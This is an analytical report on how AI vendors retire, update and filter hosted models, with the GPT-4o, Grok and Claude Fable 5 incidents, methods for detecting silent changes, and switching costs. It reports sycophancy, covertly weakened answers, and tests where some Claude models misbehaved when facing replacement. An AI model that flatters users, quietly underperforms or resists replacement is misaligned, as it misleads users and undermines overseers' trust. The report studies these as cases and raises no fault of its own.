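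Google has two sets of rules for retiring models. On its cloud platform, as of May 2026, Google announced a model's retirement date once the next stable version was out, blocked new access a month before that date, and returned errors after it. On the Gemini API, Google often redirects requests to a newer model instead. For example, it released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026, and announced on October 8 that requests for that model were going to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

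The table compares some recent cases. It takes OpenAI's and Anthropic's release dates from the dates in their snapshot names.

| Model | Released | Notice | End date | Length of notice | Life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | Aug 7, 2025 | June 11, 2026 | Dec 11, 2026 | 6 months | 16 months |
| GPT-4.1 | Apr 14, 2025 | Oct 14, 2026 | Jan 14, 2027 | 3 months | 21 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Aug 5, 2025 | June 5, 2026 | Aug 5, 2026 | 2 months | 12 months |
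| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sept 29, 2025 | Sept 30, 2026 | Nov 30, 2026 | 2 months | 14 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 17, 2025 | Nov 2, 2026 | Dec 1, 2026 (redirected) | 29 days | 17 months |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Aug 13, 2026 | Oct 8, 2026 | Oct 8, 2026 (redirected) | Same day | 8 weeks |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Oct 13, 2026 | Dec 1, 2026 | Dec 15, 2026 (redirected) | 14 days | 9 weeks |

Redirecting keeps a customer's software running, which is probably what a shop with a simple chatbot wants. An insurer may be better off with an error, because somebody would notice that day that its claims-sorting model was gone. If Google substitutes another model, the insurer may be relying on one that nobody there has tested. The substitute can also cost more to run. According to Google's release notes, collected in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Gemini 4 Carbon has the same rates as Argon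 but may do more billable "thinking" on complex tasks. In the notes for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google warns of changes that could break existing software even though its requests get through.

The end date for Gemini 2.5 Pro moved several times. In December 2025, Google's *Gemini 弃用*, the Chinese version of its retirement page, gave June 2026 as the earliest shutdown date. A company using the 2.5 models in production then asked on Google's developer forum what to move to, since the successors it could find were all previews. In August Google removed the shutdown dates. On September 18 it restricted the 2.5 models to people who had already used them, but said it was not retiring them and would serve them "until further notice". About six weeks later, it gave that notice for 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash. Customers got more time than Google had first indicated, but they had no reliable date to plan around.

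Previews can also end at short notice. Google gave 11 days' notice for Gemini 3 Pro Preview in February 2026, and three weeks for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in March. One developer wrote in *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* that the Flash-Lite preview was the only model that reliably did a particular job in their app, and that Gemini 3 Flash got the same simple task wrong 90 percent of the time. This account shows how a newer model can be worse for a particular customer, though it comes from one person, and building on a preview is a known risk.

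### GPT-4o in ChatGPT

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and OpenAI brought the model back. OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. The company says this feedback shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and led to settings that let users adjust how warm or enthusiastic ChatGPT is.

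On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, though the share was presumably higher among the paying subscribers who had asked for it back. Their protest had kept the model available for about six more months and led to some new settings, but OpenAI alone decided when demand was low enough to retire it.

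The date also depended on the customer. OpenAI let business, enterprise and education customers keep GPT-4o until April 3 in custom GPTs, the specialized chatbots that customers set up inside ChatGPT. Developers lost API access to chatgpt-4o-latest on February 17, after about three months' notice, according to VentureBeat. Two dated GPT-4o snapshots remain available to developers until January 14, 2027, eleven months after OpenAI removed the model from ordinary ChatGPT chats.

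### What keeping the weights gives customers

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It will also interview each model before retirement and record any preferences the model expresses, though it does not promise to act on them. Its reasons include the speculative possibility that models have interests of their own, and tests in which some Claude models misbehaved when they faced replacement. Anthropic also acknowledges that retiring a model is a loss for users who value it.

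Because of the commitment to keep the weights, Anthropic could bring the model back, which would be impossible if it deleted them. But customers cannot download the stored weights or send requests to them, and have no right to demand that Anthropic put them back into service. A company whose software depended on Opus 4.1 had to replace the model by August 5, 2026, just as it would have if Anthropic had deleted the weights.

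Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to paying users of its chat service and, by request, to developers. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company chose this model because many users and researchers were fond of its character, and it has not promised to do the same for every model. Keeping Opus 3 available was generous to the people who liked it, but Anthropic could have decided not to.

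### A vendor that never alters a model

A vendor that never changes a snapshot but retires each one a year after release might seem to have given up control over updates, because no customer's model changes overnight. Anthropic comes close to this policy with its fixed model names and the twelve-month life of Opus 4.1.

Pinning a model version lets a customer delay a vendor's changes but not prevent them. By June 2026, a customer using Opus 4.1 could move to Opus 4.6, 4.7 or 4.8 on a day that suited it, or wait until August. But if it wanted to stay with Anthropic, it could not keep Opus 4.1, and Anthropic had designed every alternative.

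The value of the delay depends on how long a customer needs for testing. If a model lasts *L* months and the customer needs *T* months to test it, the customer can rely on it for at most *L* − *T* months. If a model lasts twelve months, a shop that tests for a week can use it for nearly the whole year, while a hospital that tests for four months can use it for eight and has to spend the last four of those testing the successor. Sixty days' notice is too short for the hospital's tests, so it has to plan around the expected one-year life. Google replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash before the hospital could have finished testing it.

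So the vendor in this example still has update control. Its customers can choose when to move within the year, but they must move eventually because the vendor can retire the old model. By contrast, a customer with its own copy of an open-weight model can keep running it after the developer stops supporting it.

### Why vendors retire models

Vendors mostly say they retire models to save resources. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to how many it offers. Each model needs chips with its weights loaded in memory, even when few people are using it, and those chips could be serving a newer model. Google likewise cited capacity when it restricted access to the Gemini 2.5 models. OpenAI has mentioned declining usage, and in an April 2026 email it said it wanted to improve reliability and simplify customers' choice of model.

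These are ordinary business reasons, and software companies have long dropped support for old versions. The published schedules show no sign that vendors retire models to pressure the customers who depend on them.

Cost does not fully explain forced migration, because a vendor could charge the customers who want an old model for the machines needed to run it. OpenAI may do this for some developers who negotiate with its sales team, and Anthropic still serves Opus 3. Renting hardware for a mid-sized open model costs about $193,000 a year, as in the Inkling-Small example. A flagship would cost more, but a large bank could probably afford it, and several customers could share the bill. Vendors may have good reasons not to offer this widely, such as the engineering work involved or the difficulty of keeping old models safe, but they are still choosing which customers to serve.

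Some developers in the *Deprecation notice* thread rejected OpenAI's reasons. One objected to losing fine-tuned models that had taken a lot of work. Another talked about moving to Mistral, a French AI company, or to Chinese or open models, and a third had already found a different text-to-speech provider. A forced migration may annoy customers who can leave this easily, but it gives the vendor little leverage over them. GPT-4.1 customers who could not leave within three months had to accept half the promised notice, whatever OpenAI's reason.

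## How one change reaches every customer at once

A hospital that wants a thousand nurses to follow a new procedure has to train them in groups over several weeks. Some nurses will misunderstand the procedure, and a few will probably object to it. This is slow, but the first group may discover any faults in the procedure before the others have learned it.

An update to a hosted model reaches all users at once unless the vendor releases it to a few of them first. The vendor's machines run many copies of the same weights. To update them, the vendor loads a new version and sends users' requests to it. Every conversation from then on depends on the new weights, including any mistakes in them.

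### Three routes

A vendor can also change all of a model's answers without retraining it. For a hosted model, the answer *y* comes from a distribution that depends on three things the vendor controls:

*p*(*y* | *s*, *x*, θ*ᵣ*).

As before, *x* is the text the customer supplies. The vendor adds *s*, a standing instruction called the system prompt. The subscript *r* stands for the choice of model, which the vendor's software can make separately for each request.

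The first route is to train new weights, which changes θ. The second is to edit *s*, which is ordinary text and takes minutes to change. The third is to put a filter or router in front of the model. A filter is often a classifier, a small model that detects certain kinds of request so the vendor can block them or send them to a weaker model.

Developers who use the API are partly protected from a vendor's changes, because they can pin a snapshot and write their own system prompt. People who use the vendor's own app have neither protection. A filter can affect both groups.

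### New weights: GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI started replacing the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two accounts of the update. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

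The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), traces this to a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

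Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI relied on the quantitative results. The company expected the change to be subtle, so it did not announce the update.

Users noticed anyway, and VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread complaints. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours, and the episode lasted five days. OpenAI still had the old weights, so it could undo the update without further training.

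### New instructions: Grok in May and July 2025

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to people publicly on the social network X. On May 14, 2025, someone changed the system prompt for these replies to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, even when users had asked about something unrelated, as described in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

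xAI said an employee had made the change without authorization (Newsday, 2025) and had bypassed its review process (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches*, 2025). Because Grok's replies were public, users could see at once that something was wrong. The behavior stopped within a few hours, but xAI took longer to explain it. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the company ignored reporters' questions for more than a day.

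The July incident was worse. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the July 4 weekend, xAI told Grok in its published instructions not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. At about 11 p.m. on July 7, a software update also restored a set of discarded instructions. Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI paused Grok's replies, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The company then removed the old code and published the new system prompt.

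Editing a model's instructions is quick but has limits. A few days later, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to correct Grok's political leanings through the system prompt, but that too much of the problem came from the underlying model. Maginative (2025) quotes him as hoping the next model would fix it.

### A hidden filter: Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which the company offered only to a few trusted partners. The two models differ in their safeguards. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5 about biology or cybersecurity, for example, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 can answer it instead, and the user gets a notice.

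At first, Fable 5 still answered requests about building leading language models, but Anthropic made it less effective on them without telling the user. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original passage from the system card. The methods included altering the prompt, using adapters, and adding "steering vectors", which shift the model's internal signals to push its output in a chosen direction. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations.

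Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up other developers who might not have comparable safeguards. It was also limiting how much its competitors could use its best model. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who objected that Anthropic would keep using the model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

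People learned about the limits from a paragraph in a 319-page document, and the backlash began within hours of the release. The next day Anthropic apologized and said it would make the limits visible. By June 11 it had rewritten the system card. In its apps, flagged requests would now openly go to Opus 4.8. Developers using the API would get a refusal with a reason, unless they had chosen to have another model answer.

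Anthropic explained that a robust visible safeguard takes longer to build because users can probe it for weaknesses. It had chosen invisible limits because it could target them narrowly and release the model sooner. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the limits altogether, which it did not do.

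Even the visible filters could be hard to follow. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes the difficulties outside testers had in the days before a government order took the model offline. Anthropic's coding tool recorded switches to Opus 4.8 in a separate log, so testers had to search that log to learn which model had done a task. The filters could also greatly change the results. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93 percent when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, and 56 percent when the testers counted refusals as failures.

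Anthropic can retune these filters at any time. It changed what customers got from Claude Fable 5 within days of launch, despite its policy of fixed model names.

### Control without retraining

Only the GPT-4o update produced a new version of the whole model. xAI edited text. Anthropic may have used adapters for its hidden limits, but the underlying model was the same one its partners were using.

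Step 4 of the argument, that whoever can retrain a model decides how it changes, therefore understates a vendor's control, because vendors can also change a model's behavior cheaply and within hours, without a training run. These incidents are weaker evidence that frozen weights cause the problem. If Grok had been learning from every conversation, an xAI employee could still have edited its instructions, and Anthropic could put the same filter in front of a model that learned.

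Vendors still retrain models to make deeper changes. OpenAI used an instruction as a stopgap against sycophancy, then replaced the model's weights. Musk's complaint about Grok also suggests that instructions can only partly correct what a model has learned.

### When everyone's model fails together

When customers share a model, its failures affect them all at the same time, although sharing does not make the model fail more often. Suppose ten hospitals each use an AI model that has a serious fault on 1 percent of days. They could use ten separate models whose faults are independent, or all share one.

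| Chance on a given day | Ten independent models | One shared model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one hospital has a fault | 9.6% | 1% |
| At least two have a fault | 0.4% | 1% |
| All ten have a fault | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1% |

If ten hospitals use separate models, each with an independent 1% chance of a fault on a given day, the chance that at least one model fails that day is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. The chance that all ten fail is 0.01¹⁰. At least one hospital therefore has a problem about once every ten days, but the others can nearly always help. If the hospitals share one model with the same 1% chance of a fault, a fault occurs about once every hundred days and affects all ten. The average number of hospitals with a fault is 0.1 a day in both cases.

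A shared fault may also be harder to spot. A doctor who doubts the model's advice might ask a colleague at another hospital to check it. If the colleague consults the same model, the matching answers will reassure them both for no good reason.

Real cases fall somewhere between the two columns. If any two of *n* hospitals have faults with correlation ρ, the variance of the number that fail on a given day is

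*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ],

where *p* is the chance of a fault at each one. For these ten hospitals, a correlation of only 0.2 makes the variance 2.8 times as large as independence would. Models from different vendors probably have some correlation, since their makers train them on much of the same text and sometimes, as with Inkling, on one another's output. Customers of the same model can also differ in their prompts, and in when they move to a new snapshot.

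After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI similarly wrote that it had a responsibility to adjust because so many people were "depending on a single system for guidance."

### Whether customers can detect a silent change

To tell whether a vendor has changed a model, a customer has to compare many answers from before and after the suspected change. One strange answer does not prove a change, because the same model can answer the same question differently each time.

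In 2023, *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* by Chen, Zaharia and Zou used ordinary benchmarks to compare versions of ChatGPT. The study was a useful early warning about updates but not a practical test for secret ones, because it needed thousands of queries and compared versions that OpenAI had openly labeled as different.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a much cheaper test that needs only the model's output. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With the temperature setting at its minimum, it should pick the most probable token every time. But for some prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most probable, and the model alternates between them. Even a slight change in the weights usually breaks the tie.

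The customer first sends many very short prompts, three times each, and keeps those whose first output token varies. It then samples these prompts repeatedly to record which tokens appear. Later, it samples them again. If a token has disappeared or a new one has appeared, the model has probably changed.

The error rates are easy to work out for one prompt with two equally likely tokens. If the customer takes *n*₁ samples before and *n*₂ after, the chance of a false alarm is at most

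2(½)^*n*₁ + 2(½)^*n*₂.

If the change makes the model always choose one of the two tokens, the chance of missing it is at most (½)^*n*₁. With ten samples each time, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 0.4 percent, and the chance of missing the change is at most about 0.1 percent. With three samples afterwards, false alarms could reach about 25 percent, because an unchanged model often produces the same token three times in a row.

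Real models are messier, so the researchers' experiments used five prompts and a graded score instead of a simple yes or no. On small open models that they had deliberately altered, the score was higher for a changed model than for an unchanged one about 90 percent of the time. Checking a model every hour this way would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The researchers also checked 53 commercial endpoints (each one host's service for one model) every day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's own changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one.

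In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and compared the probabilities that the models gave to possible next tokens. They found 37 suspected changes, almost all in open-weight models on rented machines. None were on the 19 OpenAI endpoints tracked, which is some evidence that OpenAI keeps its snapshots fixed. The test cannot tell a new model from new hardware, though, and two of the hosts, Lambda and Nebius, would not give details when the researchers asked. Only 23 percent of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, returned these probabilities.

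Customers of open-weight models can also compare a host's answers with those from their own copy of the model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed such a test with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses the harder case of a host that secretly answers a tenth of requests with a cheaper model. With 200 requests, its test caught this at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 setups, and raised false alarms at most 6.9 percent of the time. It caught nothing in one setup. Neither test works on a closed model such as GPT-5 or Claude, because customers do not have the weights.

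Someone who tests constantly also has to allow for false alarms that occur by chance. A daily test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would produce about 18 false alarms a year. *Who Drifted* (2026) reports that an ordinary 5 percent test, repeated after each new observation without correcting for the repetition, raised false alarms on 75 percent of the unchanged data streams from one dataset and 67 percent from another.

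Vendors can make detection harder, whether or not they mean to. The test that uses tied tokens must be run at the lowest temperature, and Anthropic removed the temperature setting in its October 2026 API version. The test also works less well on models with hidden reasoning, because the customer cannot see the first token.

None of these methods would likely have found the original limits on Fable 5. A filter that reacts only to questions about building AI models doesn't change the answer to a test prompt like "x". A customer who sent 200 requests typical of Fable 5's overall traffic would have had about a 6 percent chance of triggering the limits at least once. Reaching a 95 percent chance would have taken about 10,000 requests, and the customer would then have had to recognize that the answer was weakened.

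Most customers would do better to test the model on the work they care about. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends that a company write down which kinds of failure it cannot accept, test for each kind several times, and review any new version that falls below its limits. An insurer, for example, could run the same thousand old claims through the model every week. This would probably catch a change that mattered to its business, though it might miss changes in unrelated tasks.

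### Why the vendors backed down

Vendors reversed or revised all of these changes within days, some within hours, which suggests that customers and public criticism do restrain them. The criticism also had some lasting effects. OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT and to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch. xAI promised new checks on who can edit Grok's prompt.

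But people had to notice the changes first, and these were unusually easy to spot. Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT, and Grok made its offensive remarks in public. Anthropic itself disclosed the limits on Fable 5. If it hadn't, the companies affected might have concluded that the model was just not very good at designing training systems.

Less obvious problems can last longer. Chauvin and colleagues note that infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 made some of Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone identified the faults. This happened even though they affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. Anthropic had no reason to want those faults, but a vendor that saved money by making a model slightly worse would have less incentive to look for the problem.

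Customers' preferences can also lead a vendor to make its model worse. Thumbs-up ratings probably helped make an update to GPT-4o sycophantic, and the users who tried it before release seemed to like it.

The critics of Fable 5 included well-known researchers with large audiences, and reporters took up their complaint within a day. An insurer whose claims model had become slightly less accurate would have a harder time, because it would have to show that the decline was more than chance and then persuade the vendor to fix it, probably without publicity. If the vendor refused, the insurer could put up with the worse model or pay to switch to another.

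## How costly it is to leave a vendor

Step 5 of the argument is that customers cannot switch vendors cheaply. For people who pay for a chatbot, the cost of switching is mostly small. Firms that have built software around a model have more to lose, but there is less evidence about them.

### Dependence and hold-up

*Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), an influential paper by the sociologist Richard Emerson, equates A's power over B with B's dependence on A. That dependence grows with how much B wants something A controls and shrinks with how easily B can get it elsewhere. A hospital may badly need a language model, but if five firms sell equally good ones, none of those firms can demand much from it.

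Vendors and their customers depend on each other. Emerson noted that the weaker side can reduce the imbalance, for example by finding another supplier or by joining forces with others in the same position. GPT-4o's users joined forces in a protest that brought the model back for six months.

How hard it is to leave a vendor depends a lot on what the customer wants. A customer who wants a good chatbot can choose among several suppliers, but one attached to GPT-4o had much less choice because OpenAI never published that model's weights.

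A customer can also lose its alternatives by committing to one vendor, which economists call the hold-up problem. Vendors have to compete for an insurer's business before it signs a contract. The insurer then spends a year fitting its prompts, tests and staff training to one vendor's model, and much of that work would be worthless with another. The vendor can now raise its price or shorten its notice periods, and the insurer will accept any change that costs it less than starting again. An insurer that expects this can ask for fixed terms in a long contract. It may also build less on the model than would otherwise be worthwhile, which hurts the vendor too.

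### Putting a price on it

Suppose the insurer's vendor charges *p* a month and an equally good rival charges *r*. Switching would cost *S*, and the insurer looks *T* months ahead. Over that time, staying costs *pT* and leaving costs *S* + *rT*. Ignoring interest, the insurer stays as long as

*p* − *r* ≤ *S*/*T*.

If switching costs $600,000 and the insurer looks 24 months ahead, the vendor can charge up to $25,000 a month more than its rival. It could also keep its price the same and let the service get worse, as long as the decline costs the insurer less than $25,000 a month.

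A better rival reduces this margin. If the rival's model would save the insurer a further *g* a month, perhaps because it sends fewer claims to human reviewers, the vendor can charge at most *S*/*T* − *g* a month more than the rival. That is $15,000 if *g* is $10,000. If *g* is $30,000, the vendor has to charge at least $5,000 a month less than the rival to keep the insurer. The rival could also offer to pay part of the $600,000 switching cost.

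The formula assumes that staying takes no work, but vendors keep retiring models. When its model is shut down, the insurer has to test and adjust to a successor even if it stays with the same vendor. If that costs *M*, the extra cost of leaving is *S* − *M*. If *M* is $200,000, the vendor's margin falls from $25,000 a month to about $16,700.

Update control and switching costs, the argument's two sources of vendor leverage, partly work against each other. A vendor that makes its customers migrate every year gives them a regular occasion to consider other vendors, as some developers did when OpenAI announced its shutdowns.

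Published prices protect customers as well. A vendor with one price list cannot charge the insurer an extra $25,000 without also charging more to new customers, who can choose another vendor without a switching cost. This protection matters most while the market is growing quickly, and it helps less if a large customer has a privately negotiated contract.

### What card payments show about consumers

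The best evidence on consumers comes from *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. It uses anonymized US card records covering 174 million people and 114 billion transactions between January 2021 and April 2026. The paper identifies subscriptions to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI from payment descriptions and follows each person over time.

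The records came from the payments company Fiserv. In *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*, Nordqvist (2026) explains that the main analysis kept only months in which a person made at least 20 transactions, to make it likely that the card was that person's main one. This left 82 million people. One of the four researchers is a paid consultant to Fiserv, but he says the company did not direct the work.

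In April 2026, 2.9 percent of these consumers paid for at least one of the four services. Most first-time subscribers had stopped paying within a year. The table combines the figures in Faisal (2026), in *Harvard Study*, with the one-year rates for Google and xAI from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (2026). Most of the figures are approximate. Google's lower one-year figure is the bottom of the range that Egan and colleagues give for the four providers.

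| Share still paying after | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 77% | 65% | 55% | 45% |
| xAI | 65% | 50% | 40% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 65% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Google | Lowest of the four | Lowest of the four | Lowest of the four | 20–25% |

Netflix and Spotify kept roughly 70 percent of their subscribers for a year in the same data.

Much of the loss happens early, though. Of the OpenAI subscribers who lasted six months, about 82 percent (45 out of 55) were still subscribed after another six. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* has a similar figure from a separate panel of emailed receipts. Among people paying for ChatGPT at the end of December 2025, 80.4 percent of those who did not also pay for Claude were still subscribed six months later, compared with 72.5 percent of those who did. The panel may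 miss some cancellations. Many people apparently try a chatbot for a month or two and give up, while those who find it useful mostly stay.

Retention is a poor measure of switching costs. People may stay because they like the service, and those who cancel may go back to a free version instead of a rival. How users react to prices and new models is more informative. Egan and colleagues' model of demand implies that a provider would lose 46 percent of its paying users if it raised its price by 10 percent, an elasticity of about −4.6. In the textbook case of a profit-maximizing firm with one product, the markup as a share of the price equals one divided by the elasticity, ignoring the minus sign. Here that is about 22 percent, or a little over $4 on a $20 subscription. A much larger markup would reduce the provider's profit.

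Switching also rises when a stronger model comes out. According to 凤凰网, in the month when OpenAI or Anthropic released one, the share of users who switched to it from another provider or resubscribed rose by about 25 percent. People who value one of the two companies also tend to value the other, with a correlation of 0.89.

Egan and colleagues conclude that providers will have little power over prices unless one of them builds a model the others cannot match. That seems right for consumers, although the data miss some payments through app stores and end in April 2026. Providers are also trying to make their services harder to leave. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) describes how Google began connecting Gemini to users' Gmail, photos and search history at the start of 2026. A rival would need the same access to give equally personal answers. The rollout came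 too late to affect the one-year retention figures much.

### Firms change suppliers, but they have more to move

Card data on individuals don't show how easily hospitals or insurers can switch vendors. A consumer who leaves ChatGPT may have to move some saved conversations and files. Nordqvist points out that a firm also has to check the new vendor's security, set up administrative controls and train its employees. The firm may also need to rewrite its prompts, since a prompt that works well on one model can work badly on another. It cannot take a fine-tuned hosted model with it, and it can take notes or documents stored with the old vendor only if that vendor lets customers export them.

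Business software vendors can have lasting relationships with their customers. Lisa cites a survey in which the median vendor kept 91 percent of its existing customers' annual revenue in 2025. Those vendors sell all kinds of programs, from payroll to scheduling, so the figure is only weak evidence about AI models.

The market for AI models is concentrated. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) cites estimates by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that at the end of 2025 Anthropic had 40 percent of the enterprise market, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. Economists often measure concentration by adding the squares of the firms' market shares. For these three firms alone, the sum is 2,770, well above the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market in the US antitrust agencies' 2023 guidelines.

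The leading AI vendors change places. In Menlo's figures, OpenAI led the enterprise market until Anthropic passed it. Ramp's *2026 summer spending benchmarks* (2026), based on payments by more than 70,000 businesses, also shows Anthropic overtaking OpenAI in 2026, and describes low switching costs and weak customer loyalty. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) used data from Microsoft's Azure cloud and from OpenRouter, the gateway to many hosts, and found that the leading models and their makers changed often.

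Changes in market share can overstate how easily customers can leave a vendor, because a leading vendor can lose share without losing a single customer. If a vendor with half the market keeps all its existing business but wins no new business, its share falls to a quarter when the market doubles. Spending on AI has grown so quickly that new customers' choices could account for much of the change in vendors' shares.

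The behavior of individual firms would be better evidence of how costly it is to leave a vendor, but the findings are mixed. Asoni, Farronato and colleagues (2025), in *Contested Ground*, surveyed business leaders and found firms using several providers, probably because they were wary of lock-in. Demirer and colleagues, some of whom work for Microsoft or Amazon, also found that a growing share of firms used more than one model. But most firms used a single model for most of their work, which suggests they were trying out the others rather than relying on them.

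Demirer and colleagues' early estimate of price sensitivity is much lower than the one for consumers. They found that a 10 percent price increase reduced use by only slightly more than 10 percent in the short run. The two estimates are not strictly comparable, because theirs concerns the amount of use and the consumer estimate concerns the number of subscribers. Still, firms would probably react more strongly if they could switch overnight.

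Prices have mostly fallen, whereas one would expect them to rise if vendors were exploiting locked-in firms. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) puts the effective price of a million tokens at $0.68 in late summer, down 41 percent from $1.15 in March, after both OpenAI and Anthropic had announced cuts. Part of the fall may come from firms moving to cheaper models. Jones (2026), in *New CCIA Study Finds Generative AI Market Remains Dynamic and Competitive*, also reports plunging prices and frequent changes of leader, but writes on behalf of a technology industry association that has an interest in showing that the market needs no new rules.

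### When the supplier is also a rival

Besides changing its prices and other terms, a vendor can refuse to serve a customer, as has happened to several firms that competed with Anthropic.

Anthropic's commercial terms, as quoted by Brookings, forbid customers from using its models "to build a competing product or service" without its approval. In 2025 Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a coding startup that OpenAI was about to buy, and later OpenAI. In January 2026 it blocked xAI, which had been using Claude through Cursor. Google and OpenAI have narrower terms, which forbid using their services or output to develop competing models.

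These terms hardly matter to most hospitals, but they matter a great deal to a company that sells software built on a model, because vendors are moving into the same business. Cursor was one of Anthropic's best customers when Anthropic launched Claude Code, a direct competitor. Cursor then built its own models from open-weight ones, which made it less dependent on Anthropic, much as Emerson's account would suggest.

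Brookings argues that, for now, a vendor probably can't do a firm much harm by refusing to serve it, because the firm can switch to an equally capable model from another vendor. If all three large vendors refused, the firm could still use an open-weight model, as many startups already do. The risk is greater for a firm whose product needs the best closed model and competes with every company that makes one.

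Easy switching between models may be pushing vendors into their customers' markets. Brookings cites Mihir Kshirsagar, a lawyer at Princeton, who argues that if models become interchangeable and earn thin margins, their makers will need income from applications to pay for their data centers. An application that contains a firm's files, permissions and daily routines is usually harder to replace than the model it runs on. Easy switching between models could therefore lead vendors to sell products that are harder to leave.

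### Why a vendor might keep its price low

In theory, customers can be locked in to a vendor even when its prices are low. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* sets out an economic model with two periods and three firms. In the first period, an established developer chooses its license fee and how open to make its AI model. Openness means the information, tools and rights it makes publicly available. A second firm, the deployer, pays to adapt the AI model and sells a product based on it. In the second period, a new developer enters with a competing AI model, and the deployer chooses between the two.

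As more people use the deployer's product, its staff better understand the developer's model, including where it fails and which adjustments work. This makes further work on that model cheaper, but not work on a competing model. When the developer publishes more about its model, the deployer can adapt that model more easily now, but much of that information also makes a rival's model easier to adapt later.

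The developer's best strategy depends on how much the deployer learns from use.

| How much the deployer learns | Strategy | Fee | Openness | What the deployer does when a rival enters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Little | Harvest | High | Full | Leaves |
| More | Defend | High | Restricted | Stays |
| A great deal | Dominate | Low | Greater, but still partial | Stays |

When there is little learning, keeping the deployer would cost the developer too much, so the developer earns what it can before the deployer leaves. With more learning, the developer can keep the deployer by withholding information that would help the rival. When learning is very strong, charging a low fee works better. The low fee encourages the deployer to build more and gain more users, and the resulting experience keeps the deployer from leaving even though the developer publishes more information.

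The 2026 price cuts are equally consistent with the Dominate strategy and ordinary competition. The two would look the same until a customer had a good reason to leave. They differ in how much of the customer's know-how would carry over to another model.

In the theory, forcing developers to be open can backfire. If openness makes the rival so attractive that the developer can no longer keep the deployer, the developer has no reason to charge a low fee and switches to Harvest. The deployer then pays more and does less with the model at first, which can outweigh the later benefit of an easier choice. The problem can disappear when the deployer can take its experience to the rival.

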